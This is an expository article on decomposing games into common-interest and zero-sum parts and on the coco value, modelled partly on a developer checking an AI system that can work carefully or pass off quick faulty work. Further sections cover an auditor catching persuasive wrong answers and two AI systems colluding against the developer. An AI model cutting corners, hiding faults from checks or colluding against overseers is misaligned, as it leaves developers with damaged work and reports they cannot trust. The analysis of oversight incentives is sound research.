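# Splitting games into zero-sum and common-interest parts, and using the split to model AI alignment

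## Conflict, common interest and the games in between

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, whatever one player gains the other loses. In a common-interest game, the players gain and lose together, like two people trying to find each other in a crowd. Most situations fall between these extremes. Every two-player game with numerical payoffs can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a zero-sum game and a common-interest game. This split is attractive for work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as the people responsible for them intend, where talk of a system being "partly aligned" with its developer is usually loose. The split seems to offer a way to quantify partial alignment, but how well it does so depends on what the payoffs represent.

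### The two pure cases

A normal-form game consists of a list of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A two-player game can be written as a table. One player picks a row and the other picks a column, each without first seeing the other's choice, and the cell where they meet lists the row player's payoff followed by the column player's. The row player's payoffs form a matrix A, and the column player's payoffs form a matrix B.

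Matching pennies is the standard example of pure conflict. Each player shows heads or tails. The row player takes both coins if they match, and the column player takes them if they don't.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs in every cell add to zero, so B = −A and the game is zero-sum. *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory*, a chapter of Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook *Multiagent Systems* (2009), illustrates the opposite case with two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules. Each driver picks left or right. Both get 1 if they pick the same side and 0 if they don't, so A = B.

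A player's best response is the strategy that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone. The drivers have two obvious equilibria, both keeping left and both keeping right. Matching pennies seems to have none, because in every cell one player would do better by switching.

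The game does have an equilibrium if players can randomise. A pure strategy is a single action, while a mixed strategy gives each action a probability, and players judge it by its average payoff. Suppose the column player shows heads with probability q. The row player then expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Unless q is one half, one of these is higher, so the row player will always choose that action, and the column player can exploit this. When q is one half, the row player is indifferent between heads and tails and so has no reason not to randomise too. The game's only equilibrium is for each player to show heads half the time. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies.

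A mixed strategy can describe a player choosing at random, one player's uncertainty about the other, or how often a player takes each action over many rounds. The last interpretation suits software that does thousands of similar jobs.

A player's maxmin value is the highest average payoff the player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies, a pure strategy guarantees only −1, while choosing heads or tails with equal probability guarantees an average of 0. The player's minmax value is the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold the player. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, the two values are equal in any finite two-player zero-sum game, and every equilibrium pays the player exactly that amount. The row player's amount is called the minimax value of the game.

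Common-interest games also have an obvious value, the largest payoff in the table, but the players may not reach it. If the two drivers each choose a side at random with equal odds, that is also an equilibrium. Each driver's expected payoff is then only one half, because they meet head-on half the time even though their interests don't conflict.

Games between these extremes may have no single obvious value. In Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to see a film together but disagree about which one. Their payoffs are (2, 1) if they both go to the first film, (1, 2) if they both go to the second, and zero each if they go separately. Both joint outings are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, both randomise and each has an expected payoff of two thirds, which is worse for both than either outing.

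The economist Thomas Schelling did the most to draw attention to this middle ground. In *A Reorientation of Game Theory*, part of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) treats the two pure kinds as limiting cases and calls every other game a "mixed-motive game". He illustrates the range with Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty on separate trains, each deciding whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins by avoiding Moriarty and Moriarty wins by finding him, the game is pure conflict. If both win by meeting, it is pure coordination. If both want to meet but each prefers a different station, it is mixed.

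He also offers a test, which plots each outcome as a point with one player's payoff on each axis. In a game of pure conflict the points lie on a line that slopes down, and in one of pure common interest they lie on a line that slopes up. In a mixed game, a line through at least one pair of points slopes down and a line through at least one other pair slopes up. When Schelling shared the 2005 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credited him with stressing that almost all decision problems involving several people are mixed (*Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory*, 2005). The Cooperative AI Foundation's teaching unit *Mixed Motive Settings* gives AI researchers a further reason to concentrate on mixed games: companies already have commercial motives to make AI agents perform well where everybody's objectives coincide.

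### What payoffs measure

In standard game theory, payoffs represent a player's preferences, not amounts of money or happiness. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern constructed them by assuming a player who can rank both outcomes and lotteries over outcomes, and whose rankings obey a few axioms. One axiom rules out cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Another, continuity, requires that for any outcome ranked between two others, the player finds some gamble between those two exactly as good. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst 0. To find the utility of an outcome in between, we take the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the player finds exactly as good, and use its probability of the best outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a player who satisfies the axioms ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

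The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, though. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by the same positive number and then adding a constant to each (a positive affine transformation) gives numbers that describe the same preferences. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They have different zero points and degree sizes, but if one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit.

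Each player's payoff scale can therefore be chosen independently, which causes problems when one player's payoffs are added to another's. Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare this to receiving payments in two currencies without knowing the exchange rate. Ten units of the first and three of the second are certainly better than nine and three, but most other comparisons are impossible. Outcomes can still be compared by Pareto domination, where one outcome dominates another if it is at least as good for every player and better for at least one. Pareto domination is not enough for the split into conflict and common interest, which adds and subtracts the two players' payoffs, so changing one player's units changes the result.

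One common way to get a shared scale is to assume transferable utility, meaning that the players can pay each other in a unit both value equally. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, separate two assumptions that are often made together. The first is that a player's utility from an outcome x plus an amount of money m has the form u(x) + m, so an extra dollar is worth the same whatever else happens. The second is that the rules allow payments. Under the first assumption, the difference between two payoffs is the amount a player would pay to get one instead of the other, so money fixes the unit of utility and only an additive constant remains arbitrary. This doesn't imply that a dollar does both players the same amount of good. The assumption is also an approximation, reasonable when payments are small compared with the players' wealth.

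Allowing players to pay each other can change a game substantially. In one of Kaneko and Wooders's examples, three people vote between two options, one worth (10, 10, 0) to them and the other worth (0, 0, 15). Without payments, those are the only possible results. With payments, the voters could pick the first option and the first two could each give 5 to the third, ending at (5, 5, 10). Schelling noticed that payments can also bring conflict into a game of pure common interest, if one partner can threaten to wreck the result unless paid.

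### A developer and an AI system

The relationship between a developer and an AI system resembles one that economists have long studied, between a principal and the agent that does a task on the principal's behalf. The usual worry, according to CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, is hidden action. A car owner, for example, can't see how carefully a mechanic works, and careful work takes the mechanic effort. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies this analysis to AI, where the human principal is likely to know less than the agent. The difficulty comes from differences in information as well as conflicting interests. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that a principal with full information can in theory write a contract that brings a self-interested agent into line, but an agent with exactly the principal's incentives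 can still go wrong if the two know different things.

A small game models the clash of interests. A developer gives an AI system a task, such as changing a program. The system can work carefully or quickly. The developer can't tell which by looking, and can either accept the result or check it.

| Developer, AI system | Careful | Quick |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 4, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **Check** | 2, 2 | 0, −2 |

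Careful work is worth 4 to the developer, and checking work subtracts 2, so careful work that the developer checks yields 2. Quick work contains faults. If the developer accepts it unchecked, the faults cause damage in use, and the developer's payoff is −2. If the developer checks it, the faults are found in time and repaired. The repaired work is worth 2, and subtracting 2 for the check leaves 0.

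The payoffs also represent the developer's preferences between gambles. The payoff of 2 for checking careful work implies that the developer finds this outcome exactly as good as a lottery with a two-thirds chance of accepting careful work and a one-third chance of accepting quick work, since 4 × 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 2.

For the system, approval brings 4, and careful work uses time and computation worth 2. Careful work therefore brings a net 2 whether or not anyone checks it. Quick work brings 4 if it passes and a penalty, −2, if the developer catches it. The system need not want anything in the human sense, because the numbers can stand for the reward that training has shaped it to pursue. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "incentive" in this way: a system has an incentive towards a behaviour when the training signal makes that behaviour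 more likely.

No cell of the table is an equilibrium, because in each one a player would gain by switching. If the system is careful, the developer does better to accept (4 rather than 2). If the developer accepts, the system does better to be quick (4 rather than 2). If the system is quick, the developer does better to check (0 rather than −2), and if the developer checks, the system does better to be careful (2 rather than −2).

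So both must randomise, each in the proportion that leaves the other indifferent. If the developer accepts with probability p, the system gets 2 from careful work and 4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2 from quick work. These are equal when p = 2/3. If the system is careful with probability q, the developer gets 4q − 2(1 − q) = 6q − 2 from accepting and 2q from checking. These are equal when q = 1/2. In equilibrium the developer accepts two-thirds of jobs, the system does half of all jobs carefully, and the average payoffs are 1 for the developer and 2 for the system.

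That is a poor result, because Accept/Careful, with payoffs of (4, 2), would leave the developer 3 better off and the system no worse off. But Accept/Careful isn't stable, because the system would gain 2 by cutting corners if it knew the developer would accept the work.

The example is an inspection game, an old type of game that social scientists use to study police and offenders. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the feature that makes these games notorious, which is that each side's equilibrium behaviour depends only on the other side's payoffs. If the penalty for quick work that the developer catches rises from 2 to 8, the system is still careful exactly half the time and the developer's average payoff stays at 1, but the developer now accepts five jobs in six.

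Agarwal and colleagues find the same pattern in a model of AI training, where a "solver" may give persuasive wrong answers and an "auditor" gives up some payoff to check them. Here too, the only equilibrium is mixed, and harsher penalties for the solver give the auditor less reason to check.

Real learners may never settle at such an equilibrium. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, large populations whose members imitate whoever does better circle around the equilibrium without reaching it. In small populations, one strategy eventually dies out by chance, and heavy penalties make it more likely to be crime. Agarwal and colleagues respond to the same instability by adjusting the rewards throughout training, to keep the solver and auditor near the point where the solver behaves and the auditor leaves it alone, which corresponds to Accept/Careful. In their programming experiments, this cut false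 answers by up to 52%.

It would also help if the developer could commit in advance to checking slightly more than a third of all jobs. The system would then always do better by working carefully, and the developer's average payoff would be just under 10/3. But a developer who expects careful work would prefer to skip the check on each single job. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) includes this problem in a model of paying for AI work, where a principal who hasn't committed in advance can credibly inspect at random only when inspecting and not inspecting are equally good for it.

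The game is mixed by Schelling's test. Moving from Check/Quick to Accept/Careful raises both payoffs by 4, but moving from there to Accept/Quick lowers the developer's payoff by 6 and raises the system's by 2. The test classifies games but doesn't measure how much of this one is conflict and how much is shared interest.

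## Splitting payoffs into a half-sum and a half-difference

The sum-and-difference split treats each outcome separately. When the developer accepts careful work, the developer gets 4 and the system gets 2. The average is 3, and the developer gets 1 more than that while the system gets 1 less, so (4, 2) = (3, 3) + (1, −1). Repeating this in every cell produces two tables, one in which the players' payoffs are equal and one in which they sum to zero.

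For payoff matrices A and B, the common-interest part is C = (A + B)/2 and the zero-sum part is Z = (A − B)/2. The row player's payoff is C + Z, which equals A, and the column player's is C − Z, which equals B. The calculation takes two steps per cell:

1. Add the two payoffs and halve the total. This is the cell's entry in C, and both players get it.
2. Subtract that entry from the row player's original payoff. This is the cell's entry in Z. The row player gets it, and the column player gets the same number with the opposite sign.

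*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates the split with two hot-dog vendors. Each vendor goes either to the airport, where there are 80 customers, or to the beach, where there are 200. If they go to the same place, they share the customers equally. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1.

| Vendor 1, vendor 2 | Profits | Entry in C | Entry in Z |
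|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 120, 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Airport, beach | 240, 200 | 220 | 20 |
| Beach, airport | 600, 80 | 340 | 260 |
| Beach, beach | 300, 100 | 200 | 100 |

In C, the best outcome is for vendor 1 to take the beach and vendor 2 the airport, which earns them $680 in total. In Z, vendor 1 wants a high number and vendor 2 a low one, and each does better at the beach wherever the other goes. Each also does better at the beach in the original game, so both go there and make only $400 in total.

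In an earlier draft, *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, Kalai and Kalai (2010) describe the two parts as an equal share and a payoff advantage. C is what each player would get if they pooled their payoffs and divided them equally. Z is half the amount by which the row player's payoff exceeds the column player's. "Common interest" is therefore a technical term. When vendor 1 makes $600 and vendor 2 makes $80, C is $340 for both, even though vendor 2 would prefer a different location.

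On Schelling's diagram, the outcomes with equal payoffs lie on a diagonal line. The point on that line closest to (4, 2) is (3, 3), and the step from there to (4, 2) is at right angles to the line. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) shows that the same holds for whole games. If we multiply each payoff in a common-interest game by the matching payoff in a zero-sum game, the products add up to zero, because the two players' products cancel in every cell. This makes C the closest common-interest game to the original and Z the closest zero-sum game, if distance is the square root of the summed squared differences in payoffs. The sum of squared payoffs in the original game also equals the sum for C plus the sum for Z, so one way to measure each part's size is by its share of that total.

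### Why there is only one such split

The formulas for C and Z work for any A and B, so a split always exists. It is also unique. Suppose a common-interest game with payoffs X and a zero-sum game with payoffs Y for the row player add up to the original game. Then X + Y = A and X − Y = B. Adding these equations gives 2X = A + B, and subtracting them gives 2Y = A − B, so X = C and Y = Z.

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) expresses this split in linear algebra by writing the space of two-player games as the direct sum of the zero-sum games and the common-interest games. The proof gives the formulas and then shows that the only game of both kinds is the one whose payoffs are all zero. If a zero-sum game (u, −u) and a common-interest game (v, v) add up to a table of zeros, then u + v = 0 and v − u = 0, so u and v are both zero. Each game therefore has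 only one split, because subtracting one split from another would leave such a pair. The split also loses no information, since the developer's game has eight payoffs, and C and Z have four independent numbers each.

The split is unique only if the common part must give both players equal payoffs. In a longer version of their work, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) consider dividing the total in some other fixed proportion, α to one player and 1 − α to the other. The remainder still sums to zero, but it is a different game. If the developer's share is two-thirds, then Accept/Careful splits into (4, 2) + (0, 0), and the conflict in that cell disappears. Equal division is natural when the payoffs are dollars, but harder to justify when one player's payoff is a developer's preference and the other's is a training reward.

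### Where the split comes from

Candogan and colleagues credit the idea to *Informational Properties of the Nash Solutions of Two Stochastic Nonzero-Sum Games* (1974), in which Basar and Ho asked how both players are affected when one of them gets better information. In one model, two firms compete, and better information about demand raises a firm's own average profit and lowers its rival's. In the other, the players have the same objective but different costs of acting, and better information for either one helps both. Basar and Ho call an equilibrium "zero sum dominated" in the first case and "team dominated" in the second, and treat zero-sum games and team problems as the two extremes of a wider class. But they sort games by how equilibrium payoffs respond to information, and don't divide the payoffs themselves into a half-sum and a half-difference.

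Kalai and Kalai did the most to make the formula well known. In the 2011 version of their paper, they remark that some people seem to have known it earlier, but that they know of no published statement. They also point out that their zero-sum part resembles a "difference game" that Nash used in 1953 to work out how strong each side's threats are in bargaining. They published the paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* as *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2013). By then, Candogan and colleagues had argued for a different decomposition, based on incentives instead of payoffs.

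### The developer's game in two parts

For the developer and the AI system, the common-interest part C is:

| Developer, AI system | Careful | Quick |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Check** | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |

The zero-sum part Z is:

| Developer, AI system | Careful | Quick |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 1, −1 | −3, 3 |
| **Check** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

If C were the whole game, the system would work carefully and the developer would accept the work without checking it. In C, careful work is better for both players whether or not the developer checks it, and accepting is better whether the work is careful or quick. Accepting quick work does damage, but checking it gains the developer only 2 and loses the system 6, so their average falls by 2. The developer's reason to check therefore comes entirely from Z, where checking quick work raises the developer's payoff from −3 to 1.

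If a player changes its action while the other player's stays fixed, its gain in the original game is the sum of its gains in the zero-sum and common-interest parts.

| Change | Gain in C | Gain in Z | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer accepts careful work instead of checking it | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Developer accepts quick work instead of checking it | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| System is careful instead of quick when the developer accepts | 2 | −4 | −2 |
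| System is careful instead of quick when the developer checks | 3 | 1 | 4 |

C and Z favor the same choice in the first and last rows. They favor opposite choices when the developer faces quick work and when the system faces a developer who accepts everything. In both of these cases Z outweighs C by 4 to 2, which is why the game has no stable cell.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

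| Row player, column player | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player's payoffs in the two parts are:

| Row player's action | C, if the other cooperates | C, if the other defects | Z, if the other cooperates | Z, if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |

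In C, cooperation is dominant, meaning that it is the better action whatever the other player does. Defecting loses 0.5 against a cooperator and 1.5 against a defector. In Z, defection is dominant and always gains 2.5. Since 2.5 is more than either loss, defection is dominant in the game as a whole, with a net gain of 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The game is symmetric, so both players defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

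We would miss some of this if we looked only at equilibria. Suppose we swap the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so that both players get 1 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect. Defection is still dominant and Z hasn't changed, but defection is now dominant in C too. This game, called Deadlock, has the same equilibrium as the prisoner's dilemma, but here the players do well by following their own interests.

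In *Classification by decomposition*, Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues (2021) argue that this kind of tension makes a game interesting. They consider all symmetric games with two players and two actions, and compare three numbers for each: the gain from defecting in Z, and the gains from defecting in C against a cooperator and against a defector. For the prisoner's dilemma above, these are 2.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The researchers sort the games into 24 classes by the signs and relative sizes of these numbers, and the well-known games fall into different classes. They also used a genetic algorithm to evolve strategies for repeated play, and describe the results as preliminary support for their classes. The scheme is attractively simple, but it covers symmetric games, where there is an obvious way to put the two players' payoffs on one scale because they are mirror images, and the developer's game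 is not symmetric.

### Equilibria don't add up

We can't solve the original game by solving C and Z separately and combining the answers, even though both are easy to solve. The payoffs from C and Z add up for any pair of strategies, including mixed ones. But an equilibrium depends on which action is best for each player, and the best action in a sum of two games may be best in only one of them.

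The problem appears if we change the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual defection pays each player −1 instead of 1. Z doesn't change. In C, defecting against a defector now loses 3.5 instead of 1.5, so cooperation is still dominant. Each part therefore has the same single equilibrium as before, mutual cooperation in C and mutual defection in Z. But in the full game, defecting against a defector now gains 2.5 from Z and loses 3.5 from C, so a player who expects the other to defect does better to cooperate. The game has become Chicken, in which two drivers each want the other to swerve. It has two pure-strategy equilibria, in each of which exactly one player defects.

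So no rule that combines only the equilibria of C and Z could give the right answer for both games. We also need the sizes of the incentives. Böörs and colleagues give the conditions for an equilibrium in symmetric games with two actions. For example, mutual defection is an equilibrium if the gain from defecting in Z is at least as large as the loss from defecting in C, when the other player defects. With a gain of 2.5, mutual defection is an equilibrium if the loss is 1.5 but not if it is 3.5.

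In the C part of the developer's game, the developer always accepts and the system is always careful, but Z has only a mixed equilibrium. If the developer accepts with probability p, the developer's average payoff in Z is p when the work is careful and 1 − 4p when it is quick, and these are equal when p = 1/5. If the system is careful with probability q, the developer's average payoff in Z is 4q − 3 from accepting and 1 − q from checking, and these are equal when q = 4/5.

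| | C alone | Z alone | Full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the developer accepts | always | 1/5 | 2/3 |
| How often the system is careful | always | 4/5 | 1/2 |

The acceptance rate in the full game lies between the rates in the two parts, but the rate of careful work is lower than in either part. The system is careful in all jobs in C, where careful work is dominant, and in four-fifths of jobs in Z, but in only half of jobs in the full game.

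The reason is that the system's behaviour has to leave the developer indifferent between accepting and checking. In Z, the developer gains 1 by accepting instead of checking if the work is careful and loses 4 if it is quick, so four jobs in five have to be careful before the developer is willing to accept. Adding C raises the gain from accepting careful work to 2 and lowers the loss from accepting quick work to 2, so one careful job in two is enough.

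The equilibrium payoffs of C and Z don't add up to those of the full game either. The two players' payoffs total 6 in C and 0 in Z, but only 3 in the full game. A large common-interest part means the players have a lot to gain together, but they may not get it, and they may not even behave better than they would without that part.

### Three or more players

The calculation extends to any number of players. At each outcome, the common part is the average of all the players' payoffs, and each player's remainder is their own payoff minus that average, so the remainders sum to zero. Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that this split is also unique. If we add up the players' payoffs at an outcome, the remainders cancel and leave the common part multiplied by the number of players, so the common part has to be the average.

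With three players, the remainder no longer represents direct opposition as it does with two, because two players can gain together at the expense of the third while the payoffs still sum to zero. Suppose the developer hands the checking over to a second AI system. If both systems are careless, each saves effort worth 1 and the developer loses 2. Otherwise everybody gets 0. The payoffs always sum to zero, so the common part is zero everywhere and the remainder is the entire game. Yet the two AI systems have identical payoffs at every outcome, so they have good reason to form a coalition against the developer.

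Hwang and Rey-Bellet give an example of a zero-sum game with this structure, from a model of competing firms. Two players get the same payoff, and the third loses as much as the other two gain together. Subtracting the average from everyone's payoff leaves the difference between any two players unchanged, so we can still find the coalition. But we have to compare the players in pairs to do so, because the size of the remainder doesn't show who is opposed to whom.

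The remainder can also suggest a conflict where there is none. Suppose the two drivers, who each get 1 if they choose the same side of the road, are joined by a bystander who always gets 0. When the drivers choose the same side, the payoffs are (1, 1, 0), the average is 2/3 and the remainders are (1/3, 1/3, −2/3). The bystander looks like the loser, although the drivers have taken nothing from them. A milder version occurs with two players. If the column player always gets 0, C and Z both equal A/2, so the split shows equal amounts of common interest and conflict even though the column player is indifferent.

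The zero-sum part also becomes much harder to solve with more than two players, because the minimax theorem covers only two. Consider a game in which three players each name one of the others. If two of them name each other, they get 1/2 each and the third loses 1. No player can guarantee more than −1, because the other two may always name each other. The three guarantees add up to −3 instead of 0, and the payoffs don't determine which pair will form. Kalai and Kalai's coco value, which adds the best payoff in C to the minimax value of Z, therefore has no direct counterpart for larger groups. Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative strategic games* defines a value for any number of players that accounts for the threats they can make against one another. With two players, it equals the coco value.

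## The coco value: using the split to say what each side can claim

The equilibria of C and Z don't combine into an equilibrium of the full game, and players who follow their own incentives may miss most of what they could gain together. This changes if they can sign a binding contract and pay each other. They can then choose the best outcome in C and use Z to decide who pays whom. Kalai and Kalai propose this as a general solution for two-player games. Their cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is the best payoff in the common-interest part plus the minimax value of the zero-sum part:

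coco value = (max C, max C) + (value of Z, −value of Z)

In Kalai and Kalai's hot-dog game, the highest entry in C is $340, when vendor 1 takes the beach and vendor 2 the airport. In Z both vendors choose the beach, which is worth $100 to vendor 1. The coco value is therefore (340, 340) + (100, −100) = (440, 240). Vendor 1 earns $600 at the beach, vendor 2 earns $80 at the airport, and vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160. We can think of the $160 as two payments. Vendor 1 pays $260, which leaves them with $340 each, and vendor 2 then returns $100 because vendor 1 had the stronger position. Both do better than they would together at the beach, where they would make $300 and $100.

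For the developer and the AI system, the highest entry in C is 3, at Accept/Careful. Z is worth 1/5 to the developer, who can guarantee that amount on average by accepting one job in five. Adding 1/5 to the developer's 3 and subtracting it from the system's gives the coco value, (3.2, 2.8). To reach it, the developer accepts careful work, which gives them 4 and 2, and then transfers 0.8 to the system. Without a contract, the developer would average 1 and the system 2.

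The contract can leave the developer and the system free to choose their own actions. They can agree to pool their payoffs and divide them equally, with the system paying the developer a fixed 0.2. Equal shares turn the game into C, where careful work and acceptance are both dominant, and the fixed payment doesn't affect either side's choices.

### How threats set the payment

The minimax value of Z measures bargaining power. Suppose each player announces a threat, a strategy to use if talks fail, and the two threats together would pay t₁ and t₂. Let s be the largest total in the table. If the players agree to reach s and share the gain equally, player 1 gets

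t₁ + (s − t₁ − t₂)/2 = s/2 + (t₁ − t₂)/2.

The first term is the best payoff in C, and the second is player 1's payoff in Z if both use their threats. Only the difference between t₁ and t₂ matters, so player 1 picks a threat that makes it large and player 2 picks one that makes it small. They therefore choose their threats by playing Z, much as in Nash's difference game. Kohlberg and Neyman say that Lloyd Shapley found the simple formula for games with side payments in 1984, and that Kalai and Kalai discovered it independently.

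In the developer's game, the developer threatens to accept only one job in five, and the system threatens to be careful in four jobs out of five. If both carried out their threats, the developer would average 1.84 and the system 1.44. Playing Accept/Careful instead raises their combined payoff by 2.72. Splitting that gain equally gives the developer a coco value of 3.2 and the system 2.8.

Sharing the gain equally is an extra assumption only when the players can't make side payments. Suppose the vendors can't pay each other and will both go to the beach if talks fail. Nash's bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which here means tossing a coin to decide who gets the beach, for average profits of (420, 140). A rule that equalises their gains would give (360, 160). If they can pay each other, they can divide the $680 however they like, and both rules give the two vendors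 equal gains. Kalai and Kalai point out that the solutions of Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten all coincide once side payments are possible, and that this justifies calling the result "the value" of the game.

### The axioms

Kalai and Kalai also show that the coco value is the only rule that satisfies five axioms:

1. **Efficiency.** The two players' values add up to the largest total in the table.
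2. **Payoff dominance.** If one player's payoff is higher than the other's in every cell, that player's value is at least as high.
3. **Shift invariance.** Adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's value and changes nothing else.
4. **Redundancy.** Adding an action that is equivalent to a mixture of existing actions changes nothing.
5. **Monotonicity in actions.** Gaining an action never lowers a player's value.

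The developer's game can illustrate the short proof that Kalai and Kalai sketch. We subtract 3.2 from the developer's payoffs and 2.8 from the system's. By shift invariance, we now need to show that both values are 0 in the new game. Its largest total payoff is 0, so the values sum to 0, and we only need to show that neither is negative.

We first show that the developer's value is at least 0. Suppose we give the system a new action that pays both players 0 whatever the developer does. The largest total is still 0, and the new action can't lower the system's value, so it can't raise the developer's. Suppose we then remove all of the developer's options except its threat to accept one job in five, a mixture that the redundancy axiom lets us treat as a single action. This can't raise the developer's value either. But the threat keeps the developer's average payoff at least as high as the system's,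 so by payoff dominance the developer's value is at least as high as the system's. The system's new action keeps the largest total at 0, so the two values still sum to 0 and the developer's is at least 0. Neither change raised the developer's value, so it was at least 0 in the original game. The same argument works for the system.

The first four axioms are fairly mild. The derivation of the coco value depends heavily on monotonicity in actions, and the main dispute about the value is whether to accept that axiom.

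### Computing the value

Finding the best entry in C takes one pass through the table. We find the value of Z by solving a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. In the developer's game, we choose a probability p of accepting and make v as large as possible while p ≥ v and 1 − 4p ≥ v. The answer is p = v = 1/5. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, so the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

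Finding a Nash equilibrium seems to be much harder. For two-player games the problem is PPAD-complete, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no polynomial-time method exists. A game can also have several equilibria with different payoffs, but only one coco value. In Battle of the Sexes the coco value is (1.5, 1.5). The couple go to either film together, and whoever prefers that film pays the other 0.5.

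This advantage is limited because the computation is fast only relative to the size of the payoff table. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that even the minimax value is of little use for a game like chess, where nobody can compute it.

A single value that is easy to compute is also useful in machine learning. *Coco-Q* (Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues, 2013) extends the coco value to stochastic games, in which the players' actions determine both their immediate payoffs and which game they play next. The method is a variant of Q-learning, in which a program estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each state and updates the estimates from experience. With two players, the estimates for each state form a payoff table. Updating them requires a single value for the next state's table, and Coco-Q uses the coco value.

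Sodomka and colleagues prove that the estimates converge, and the split helps to explain why. The sum of the two players' estimates follows the ordinary Q-learning rule for a single decision-maker, and the difference follows the rule for a zero-sum game, so each can converge separately. They also compare the strategies learned by Coco-Q and earlier methods in example games. The earlier methods have more trouble when interests are mixed. According to *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023), Nash-Q, which looks for a Nash equilibrium in each state, converges only under very special conditions, and Correlated-Q is easier to compute but has similar problems.

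### Larger groups

With more than two players, the threats come from coalitions. Kohlberg and Neyman consider every way to divide the players into two teams. They define a team's threat power as the minimax value of the zero-sum game in which the team tries to maximise its own total payoff minus the other team's. To find a player's value, we average the threat powers of the teams of each size that include the player, then average the results across all sizes.

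This rule reveals the coalition that the size of the remainder doesn't. In the earlier example, two AI systems each gain 1 and the developer loses 2 if both systems are careless. Together the systems can finish 4 ahead of the developer, so their threat power is 4 and the developer's is −4. Every other team has a threat power of 0, because neither system can do the damage alone. The developer's value is (−4 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4/3 and each system's is (0 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2/3, so in effect the developer pays each system 2/3 to be careful.

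Kohlberg and Neyman's rule also follows from axioms, but they have to replace some of Kalai and Kalai's. They consider payoff dominance unreasonable for larger groups, and instead use an axiom of balanced threats, under which every player's value is 0 if every team has a threat power of 0. Shiran Rachmilevitch had already shown in 2019 that the two-player axioms contradict each other in larger games if we add a mild condition about dummy players. In stochastic games with three or more players, measuring threats over the whole game and measuring them state by state can lead to different values.

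### Paying in a common unit

The coco value assumes that utility is transferable and that the players are risk-neutral. Kalai and Kalai say the second assumption often fails between principals and agents, because one side may be more risk-averse than the other and want to trade risk for other benefits.

The problem is worse when one side is an AI system. A developer can increase the system's reward by changing a number in the training program, but this isn't a transfer, because the developer gives up nothing. The 0.8 in the running example makes sense only if the developer can give up something that the system gains in equal measure.

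One reply is to look for an exchange rate at which no payments are necessary. *Unifying Bargaining*, a sequence of Alignment Forum posts by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, develops this idea. In the hot-dog game, switching from one way of separating the vendors to the other earns vendor 1 $360 more and vendor 2 $120 less. If we therefore count each of vendor 2's dollars as three, the game becomes symmetric and its coco value is (420, 420). Converting back to dollars gives (420, 140), which the vendors can reach by tossing a coin, without any payment. This is also Nash's bargaining solution.

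Diffractor explains the match by showing that the coco value and Nash's bargaining solution are special cases of one solution, which John Harsanyi had reached by another route in 1963. Rachmilevitch's *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) defines a similar split for bargaining solutions and a related axiom. Nash's solution is the only one that satisfies the axiom and doesn't depend on the players' choice of units. In another 2025 paper, Rachmilevitch studies when the coco value coincides with the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium.

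The general solution therefore does not need a common unit, but it is much less simple than the coco value. We can no longer get the exchange rate directly from the payoffs, and have to find one that is consistent with the outcome it produces.

### What a contract needs to observe

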